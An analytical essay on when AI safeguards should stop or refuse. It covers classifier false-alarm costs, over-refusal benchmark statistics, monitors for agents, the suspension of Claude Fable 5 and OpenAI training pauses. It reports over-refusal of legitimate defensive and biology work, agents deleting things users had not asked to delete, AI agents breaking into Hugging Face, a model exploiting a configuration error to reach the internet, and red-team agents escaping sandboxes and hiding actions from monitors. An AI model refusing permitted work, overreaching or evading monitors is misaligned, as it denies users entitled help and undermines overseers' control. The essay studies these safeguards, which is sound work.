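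Falling back to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, instead of refusing strengthens the case for a low threshold because users lose less from a false alarm. Suppose a user loses F from a refusal, but Opus 4.8's answer is worth 80% as much as Fable 5's. The user then loses only 0.2F from a false alarm. If the harm from missing a dangerous request, M, is 1,000F, the break-even probability that a request is dangerous falls from 0.1% to 0.02%. Falling back is also nearly as safe as refusing, because anyone refused by Fable 5 could have put the same question to Opus 4.8.

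Falling back to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 refuses helps some users more than others. A student asking about proteins loses very little, but a scientist who wants Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 isn't good enough may get almost no benefit. Customers who connect to the model through their own software get a plain refusal unless they turn fallback on.

Finally, Anthropic argues that the broad classifiers let it release the model sooner, because waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. This is a good argument if the only alternative was to wait, since biologists would have had to use Opus 4.8 in the meantime either way, while everyone else gained a better model. It is much weaker if Anthropic could safely have released the model with a narrower filter in June. It also justifies a temporary safety margin better than a lasting one.

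### Blocked defenders and frustrated evaluators

People who defend computer systems have to discuss attacks, so a cautious filter can easily mistake them for attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defended live systems against professional attackers. Models refused 12.2% of all the prompts and 43.8% of those about system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attack. The researchers argue that the burden of refusals falls on defenders, because attackers can use models without safeguards.

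These figures are best treated as historical, since the models date from 2024. The study also counted vague answers as refusals and didn't separate classifier blocks from the models' own refusals. Still, one result is relevant to the design of any filter. Models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students mentioned that they were authorised or on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed those statements from the refused prompts and reran the same set of tasks, the rate fell to 13.7%. Anyone can type such a claim, so it is weak evidence of good intentions, and including it seems to have made the models more likely to refuse.

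Fable 5 also frustrated the organisations that test AI models. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects several examples:

- Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its main index fell back to Opus 4.8.
- The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, reported refusals on about 35% of tasks.
- Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

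On a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI measured 93% accuracy with fallback and 56% when it counted refusals as failures. Neither number measures what Fable 5 itself can do. This makes it harder to check Anthropic's claims about how dangerous the model is, which are the main reason for the safeguards. Trusted evaluators could test the model without classifiers, but their results would then describe a product that the public can't use. (The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private test for a different reason, the 30-day data retention.)

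### Whether users move to less guarded models

In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts the visible biology and cybersecurity filters as frustrating but consistent. He objects mainly to the hidden limits on AI research. He writes that the release has made people building open models, which anyone can download and modify, more determined, and he considers an open ecosystem far safer than control by one company.

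There is also some commercial pressure. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is one founder's account, and neither he nor Lambert says how many people have left.

A harmless user who switches to another model doesn't make misuse more likely, whereas taking the battery out of a smoke alarm makes a fire more dangerous. But Anthropic loses a customer, and a defender who moves to a weaker model may do worse work. When an attacker switches, the classifier helps only if the other model is less capable. Otherwise it has prevented nothing, and M for that request is close to zero. The faster arrival of capable models without safeguards therefore weakens the case for strict refusals.

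Anthropic's own tests support this objection in one case. When it examined the bypass reported in June, it found that several less capable models could do the same things, and it described the work as routine defensive cybersecurity. Considering only the harm from that behaviour, blocking it was hardly worth any additional false alarms. Anthropic also concluded that the bypass had exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, which weakens one possible defence of blocking it, that the same method might have led to something worse. Anthropic developed the fix with the US government, whose concerns may have mattered more than the cost rule.

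Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks partly by how much capability they give a user beyond existing tools. M should measure this added capability, and applying the same measure to the safety margin would show which harmless requests are worth blocking.

### Independent tests of over-refusal

Over-refusal benchmarks are sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran several of them in August 2026 and separated the classifier's blocks from refusals written by the model. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5. FalseReject and EVOREFUSE date from 2025.

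| Benchmark | Harmless prompts | Stopped by the classifier | Refused by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 13.0% | 15.7% |
| EVOREFUSE | 582 | 10.1% | 2.2% |

The classifier stopped 517 of the 5,914 prompts labelled harmless (8.7%) and about 22% of the 601 labelled harmful. It covers only certain subjects, so the 22% is less of a failing than it would be for a general detector. The model itself refused most of the harmful prompts that the classifier did not stop.

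Other developers' classifiers blocked far fewer prompts. Of the 7,664 prompts that Jordan tried, classifiers blocked 794 for Opus 5, 146 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 38 and 19 for two Google models. But GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused 26% of the prompts in FalseReject, close to the 29% that Opus 5 and its classifier refused together.

A classifier can have a refusal rate of 17.4% on a benchmark and far below 1% in ordinary use, because people write benchmark prompts to be difficult. An average user sees something closer to the ordinary-use rate, though someone who regularly works near the classifier's boundary might experience a rate closer to the benchmark's.

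*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested only biology. It used 47 protein-design tasks, each written in versions that differed mainly in the target. For example, a harmless version might involve an ordinary human protein, and a dual-use version a bacterial toxin. The study ran each prompt five times on 19 models in May 2026, before the release of Fable 5.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused |
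|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Refusals of harmless prompts more than doubled between Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the test could not show an improvement on those. Even 235 trials without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of about 1.3%, and nobody in this test was trying to disguise a request.

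Weidener and colleagues rank the models by hit rate minus false-alarm rate, which puts Grok 4.20 first. That measure weights a percentage point of misses the same as a percentage point of false alarms. Suppose every dual-use prompt is a real danger and one biology request in 1,000 is dangerous. Opus 4.6 then has a lower expected cost than Grok 4.20 if a miss is more than about 1,650 times as bad as a false alarm. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a miss has to be more than about 166,000 times as bad.

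Many of the dual-use prompts may also be legitimate research; for example, a protein that binds to a toxin could be useful as an antidote. The researchers all work at a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had a practical interest in the subject because they had run into uneven refusals in their own work. Still, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused more harmless prompts than any Claude model, which counts against the idea that models divide neatly into guarded commercial ones and unguarded others.

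### Verified access

For professionals, Anthropic's main response to these complaints is to verify who they are. When it launched Mythos 5, Anthropic gave selected cyber defenders access and promised a similar programme for biology. It has since introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to its models with more permissive biology safeguards.

The cost rule supports this approach because verification lowers the base rate of dangerous requests. If such requests are 100 times rarer among verified scientists than among the public, blocking a verified scientist's request requires evidence about 100 times as strong. An institution's confirmation is hard for most attackers to fake, unlike a typed claim to be on the defending team.

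But verification also produces misses and false alarms. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably run offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. Such a state could presumably supply scientists with genuine credentials, so verified users still need some monitoring. Legitimate users such as students, amateurs and researchers without a recognised employer may fail the check, so the accuracy of the public classifier still matters for them.

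### What the cost rule needs

Judging whether Fable 5's threshold was right requires the base rate of dangerous requests, the classifiers' miss rate in real use, and estimates of F and M. Anthropic has published none of these, and the results of its tests with hired attackers are only a rough substitute for the miss rate.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the launch classifiers triggered in 5% of sessions, one session in a million was dangerous, and the classifiers caught every dangerous one. There would be about 50,000 false alarms for each dangerous session caught. If each false alarm cost the user $1 in a worse answer, stopping a dangerous session would have to avert more than $50,000 of harm on average for the classifiers to be worthwhile. A one in 200,000 chance of preventing a $10 billion disaster would reach that threshold. If only one session in a billion were dangerous, the threshold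 would be $50 million.

The safety margin is harder to justify than the classifiers as a whole. If it produced half of those false alarms but only 1% of the dangerous sessions caught, each extra catch would come with 2.5 million false alarms. At one dangerous session in a million, the harm averted per catch would have to average $2.5 million instead of $50,000.

Public feedback can't replace these figures because almost all of it concerns false alarms. Users complain when they see the fallback notice, competitors advertise fewer refusals, and evaluators publish refusal rates. Someone who gets real help with a weapon has every reason not to report it. In Fable 5's first three months, the changes that reduced false alarms followed user complaints, while the one that increased them followed a report from researchers who had been looking for harmful requests the classifier would miss.

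Anthropic could look for misses more systematically by sending known dangerous requests through the live system, much as it planted dangerous commands among Claude Code's permission prompts. The hard part would be disguising the requests as well as a determined attacker would.

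## Stopping AI agents, training runs and releases

A needless stop may waste only a few seconds of an AI agent's time, or it may leave people all over the world without a product for weeks, so no single threshold suits every stop trigger. There is also less evidence about the stops that cause larger losses. Researchers can test a rule for blocking single actions thousands of times in simulation, but the only recorded cases of halted training runs and withdrawn models are a few from 2026.

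### Blocking an action if any plausible theory predicts harm

The break-even rule needs a probability of harm, and different theories of how the world works may give very different ones. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that relies on the most worrying theory that still fits the evidence. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee allows only actions whose risk every member puts within a set limit, the true risk can't exceed that limit. A majority vote doesn't guarantee this, because the member who is right may be outvoted.

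The guardrail ranks theories by their probability given the data so far. It admits each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks an action if the probability of harm under any admitted theory exceeds a limit C. Setting α = 1 admits only the top theory, and lower values admit more.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory stays admitted at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, provided α is less than δ times the theory's prior probability. While the true theory stays admitted, the guardrail never underestimates the risk. The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list from the start, but not that observations are independent.

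The guardrail was tested on a simulated agent that picks one of ten options up to 25 times. Each option has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden rule determines which features earn a reward. The agent starts by treating 1,024 possible rules as equally likely and learns from noisy rewards. A reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the episode, so the options with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. A 95% guarantee in this test would require an α below about 1 in 20,000.

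Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α close to 1 rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, so many theories counted as plausible that it blocked almost every option, and the agent seldom exploded but earned little. Raising C didn't cure this, because the most pessimistic admitted theory tended to overstate the risk. In between, the guardrail did about as well as one that simply averaged the theories' predictions. (Even a guardrail that knew the true rule let the agent explode often when C was 10%, since a 10% risk taken 25 times gives a 93% chance of an explosion.)

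The break-even rule requires averaging the risk across theories, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, and a theory with a 1% probability predicts a 5% chance of harm while all the others predict none. The average risk is 0.05%, so the break-even rule allows the action, but the guardrail blocks it at any α up to 1%. The guardrail's threshold is then conservative in the sense used here. With an α of 5%, however, the guardrail would exclude that theory. It would allow the action even if the theory predicted certain disaster, which would raise the average risk to 1%, ten times the limit.

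A frightening story alone can't trigger this guardrail, because the theory behind it must keep fitting the data as more comes in. But some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting overcaution first among their open problems, and suggest that a human mentor could show the agent what is safe. They also note that a learned estimate of the risk will contain errors, which the agent might learn to exploit.

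### Controlling false alarms over a whole run

The monitor that Schirmer and colleagues tuned to limit false alarms over a whole run goes off at the first step whose safety score is below the threshold, so only the run's lowest score matters. The developer takes n past runs known to be harmless, finds the lowest score in each, and chooses the highest threshold at which the number of false alarms, k, satisfies

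(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

With 999 harmless runs and a false-alarm limit of 1%, at most nine may set off the alarm. The steps within a run don't have to be independent, because the method counts runs. To promise a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the developer needs at least 1,999 harmless runs, none of which sets off the alarm.

This guarantee holds on average over the sets of past runs a developer might have drawn. A stricter version keeps the rate below the limit for nearly all of those sets but catches fewer dangers. Both versions require new runs to resemble the old ones, and they may not when the developer gives the agent a new kind of task.

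The false-alarm limit also doesn't guarantee a low miss rate. In conversations where people tried to get a model to misbehave, the monitors caught fewer than 80% of the harmful ones. On another dataset, with a checker trained for that task, they caught nearly all. More complex monitors, which learn what scores to expect at each step, caught more wrong mathematics solutions than the single threshold, but much later. The single threshold flagged a wrong solution about halfway through, and an early alarm may be worth a few extra misses when it is used to trigger a stop.

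### The break-even rate for stopping and restarting

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how much is lost by stopping. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked this out for simulated robot arms controlled by AI models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. When a monitor predicts that an attempt will fail, the robot can stop, reset the scene and start again.

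Let p be the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures the monitor catches, and f its false-alarm rate. A failed attempt ends in a reset anyway, when its time runs out, so catching it early saves only the remaining time, S. A false alarm costs L, which is a reset plus the expected cost of finishing the task from scratch, minus the time the interrupted attempt still needed. The monitor breaks even when p × d × S = (1 − p) × f × L, so the highest affordable false-alarm rate is

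f = p/(1 − p) × dS/L

For one of the two main robot models, 13.7% of attempts failed. A monitor for lack of progress caught 88% of the failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. If a typical successful attempt uses a tenth of the resources of a reset, S is about 0.09 resets and L is about 1.24. Stopping attempts when the monitor raises an alarm would then save resources only if the false-alarm rate were below 1.0%. The actual rate was 7.25%, so using the monitor added the equivalent of about 0.08 resets to each completed task, compared with never stopping.

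Here a false alarm is about 14 times as bad as a miss, so the robot should stop only if the attempt is at least 93% likely to fail. About two thirds of the monitor's alarms were right. That is far better than most alarms in medicine or weather forecasting, but still well below the 93% needed.

Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would lower costs only if its false-alarm rate stayed below 2.0% to 3.3% on the two main robot models. None of the real monitors clearly lowered costs on those models, although they scored well on the usual measures of detection. A timer that stopped every attempt at step 168 did better than the progress monitor, adding a cost of only about 0.004 resets. Some monitors did lower costs on a deliberately weakened robot, which failed more often.

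Changing what the robot did after an alarm helped more than changing the alarm threshold. When it let go, pulled back and tried again instead of resetting, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13. But on the weakened robot, the same manoeuvre sometimes ruined attempts that could have recovered. In one setting, 51 of 87 failures had a point from which carrying on would probably have worked, while 41 had a point from which the manoeuvre would probably have worked.

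All 262 failures in the study were attempts that ran out of time, so missing one wasted a few seconds and broke nothing. If each failure left to run also did damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets, and stopping the attempt prevented that damage, the progress monitor would break even despite its false alarms. The result is a reason not to copy a 5% false-alarm limit from one system to another, but it provides little evidence about agents that can do serious harm.

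### Error rates of a coding agent's classifier

Software is much easier to restart. When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way, so a false alarm usually means just one retry. If each block ended the session instead, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would end about a third of harmless sessions within 100 independent checks.

The classifier's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision, biased towards blocking, and its second stage reasons at more length about whatever the first flags. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which an agent overreached, for example by deleting something the user hadn't asked it to delete, and on 1,000 invented attempts to send private data elsewhere.

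| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system less sensitive, but also better at distinguishing overreach from harmless actions. With both stages, the system blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of overreach. On the bell-curve model, the first stage alone would miss about 41% of overreach if its threshold were raised enough to block that few harmless actions.

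The choice between the two rows still implies a cost ratio. Suppose one action in 1,000 is an overreach. In a million actions, the second stage then prevents about 81,000 false alarms but misses about 104 more overreaches, or one for every 780 false alarms avoided. This is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 780 times as bad as a retry. If a retry costs ten cents, the average overreach would have to do less than $78 of damage, which seems low for an agent that can wipe a database. If only one action in 100,000 is an overreach, the limit rises to $7,800. Anthropic hasn't published the base rate or the costs, so outsiders can't tell which limit is closer to the truth.

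The miss rates are also very uncertain. A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases means nine misses, and the true rate could easily be anywhere between 8% and 30%. The first stage's 6.6% corresponds to three or four misses. It isn't a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over repeated runs. The estimate of how much additional real overreach the second stage misses therefore depends on five or six actions. The 52 cases also exclude overreach that nobody noticed, because they come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

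In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Lowering the threshold for danger would do little to fix this, because the classifier needs better evidence of what the user wants.

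### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A retry takes seconds, while withdrawing a model affects every customer at once. Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by Friday night nobody could use it. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night about a jailbreak its researchers had found. At least five other companies called too. On Friday, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

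The order barred foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone's access.

The government says it imposed export controls because Anthropic refused to act. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) quotes a post by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, in which he said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites Politico's report that a senior official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading. The order itself gave a broader reason. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*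 (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models.

Anthropic's side disputes much of this. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat. Another source, in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, denied that the company ever refused to fix anything. On the jailbreak, Anthropic says it found that weaker models could do the same things.

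Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic on the evidence. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, concluded that the supposed jailbreak was just the request "fix this code", but still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down.

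On Friday, officials had a warning from a company that knew the model well and was a major investor in its developer. They couldn't rule out that the same method would unlock something worse, and a short suspension would have given them time to find out. The comparison with weaker models, which Anthropic had already raised in its calls with officials, was a good reason to keep the suspension short and narrow. The eventual fix sent only the disputed kind of request to an older model. A cruder version that sent all coding requests there might have kept the rest of Fable 5 available in the meantime.

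The suspension lasted much longer than a first check of the evidence would take. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* reports that Anthropic promised in return to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases and report malicious activity.

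No one has published an estimate of the total losses. Customers lost access to Fable 5 for over two weeks, and organisations using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems lost access for two weeks. The new classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding.

It is still disputed whether the stop was a false alarm. Government testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong, which suggests that the original ones were good enough. An official worried mainly about foreign intelligence services could reply that the test did not address that concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) criticized the government for not publishing the order or the conditions Anthropic had to meet to end it.

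The episode showed that there was no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, later proposed a scoring system that would also measure how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

### OpenAI's pause in August

Two events triggered OpenAI's first long stop of the summer. In July, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the level of hacking ability defined as critical in its rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls the evidence preliminary. The company could neither show that Astra had reached that level nor rule it out.

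It paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned run and much of the work with Astra were still on hold. Other research and customer products continued.

OpenAI says the new security work was very costly and caused delays, but it gives no total. Monitoring now adds about 20% to the computation it covers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites outside experts' estimates that the computing for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack cost $4 million to $15 million. These estimates exclude the value of the lost training time.

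One lesson was that OpenAI's monitoring, which focused on the work it considered riskiest, had left out some training and testing in which models could use tools. OpenAI now monitors all such work for models above a certain capability, again using detectors that need little compute to pass suspicious cases to slower ones. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

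The 30 minutes start only once the alert has been issued, and OpenAI's target for issuing it is also 30 minutes. A real attack could run for about an hour before anyone stopped it. Pausing the job first and investigating afterwards would halve that time, and each false alarm would delay one job by half an hour.

### OpenAI's pause in September

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the pause began around 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* says the model used the error on 2 September, which may be a typo for the 20th. Training resumed without internet access. OpenAI hasn't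 said how much the 11-day pause cost.

OpenAI says it contained the original incident, which was small. In the security campaign that followed, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded, finding previously unknown flaws in widely used software, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could easily use while evading its monitors.

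A stop gives engineers a chance to look for other faults, and the ones found during this stop were more serious than the one that triggered it. An operator who considered only the original incident might call the stop an overreaction. OpenAI might have found the other faults without stopping, but it would have been training capable models in an environment with open escape routes while it looked.

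The fixes may not be complete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

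### Stopping until danger is ruled out

OpenAI began both the September pause and an earlier one in response to something it had detected. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the earlier pause, when the company cut off internal access to a model built for long tasks because it had misbehaved in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. In the Astra determination, by contrast, OpenAI imposed stricter controls before anyone had shown that the model had the dangerous ability.

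Under the break-even rule, if the probability of danger before testing is below the break-even point, a developer continues unless it finds evidence of danger. If the probability is above that point, the developer continues only after finding evidence of safety.

Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of having a dangerous ability, and the break-even probability is 0.1%. If a test would detect the ability 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.05%, so work can continue. If the test would detect it only half the time, a clean result leaves the chance at about 0.5%, five times the break-even probability. A developer that stops only when a test detects the ability would continue after a clean result from either test, but one that must first show that the risk is below break-even would remain stopped after the weaker test.

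Requiring proof of safety therefore gives a developer a reason to build better tests, since a model with poor tests stays unreleased. It can also keep a harmless model unreleased indefinitely if nobody knows how to build a good enough test. An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that Anthropic's model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems. The stop began with a detected jailbreak, but on the official's terms it could end only after the government, rather than Anthropic, had finished this separate work.

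### The case for stopping early

The main argument for a low stop threshold is that a pause can be reversed, unlike a catastrophe. Suppose a new model would be equally useful every week for a year, until a better one replaced it. A two-week pause would then lose about a twenty-sixth of the value lost by cancelling the model. If the pause would settle whether the model is dangerous, the break-even probability of danger for pausing is about a twenty-sixth of that for cancelling. If it would reveal only half of the dangers, it would avert half as much harm and the break-even probability would double, and if it would reveal nothing, it would only postpone the decision.

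OpenAI's two pauses fit this argument fairly well, because both were short and the company used them to test and repair its defences. A stop is harder to fully reverse once a model is in use. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 back on, but its customers couldn't recover the work they had lost. A stop after release also doesn't undo harm already done.

### Competitors, interrupted work and disabled triggers

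One argument against stopping is that competitors will continue, but it applies more to misuse than to accidents. As with refusals, a stop averts less harm from misuse if attackers can soon get the same help elsewhere. For accidents, suppose four companies are each training a system with an independent 1% chance of escaping and causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 3.9%. If one company stops, the chance falls to about 3.0%, so that company has removed nearly all the risk its own system added, even though the other three continue.

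A company that stops may still lose customers, staff and influence, and Anthropic has changed its rules with competitors in mind. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under that version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is good evidence that competition weakens promises to stop, but not that pausing would have been useless. If every company reasons this way, all of them will carry on when the race is closest, even if each would prefer that they all stop.

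OpenAI still says it will slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, and cites the August pause as an example of that commitment. So competition doesn't prevent every voluntary stop. But both pauses lasted about two weeks or less, and OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stresses that other research, training and products continued during the first. Neither pause shows what a company would do if it needed to stop everything for six months.

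Stopping can also do harm. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable, so it needs a safe state to stop in, such as the last complete backup. The June export controls cut off people who were using Mythos 5 to find security weaknesses before attackers did. If attackers had comparable tools, the two-week loss of access made computer systems less safe.

Frequent stops also give people a reason to remove the trigger. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tuned their robot monitors for the lowest cost, the resulting threshold never raised an alarm on new attempts in five of the eight settings. That was sensible for robots whose failures only waste time. A company might do the same with a monitor that guards against something much worse if it counts the cost of its stops but not the cost of a disaster that hasn't happened.

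A company can't lift a stop that a government imposes, but others may try to. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's legal powers. The law firm calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or use. If a court ruled that the government lacked this power, officials couldn't use it against a more dangerous model either.
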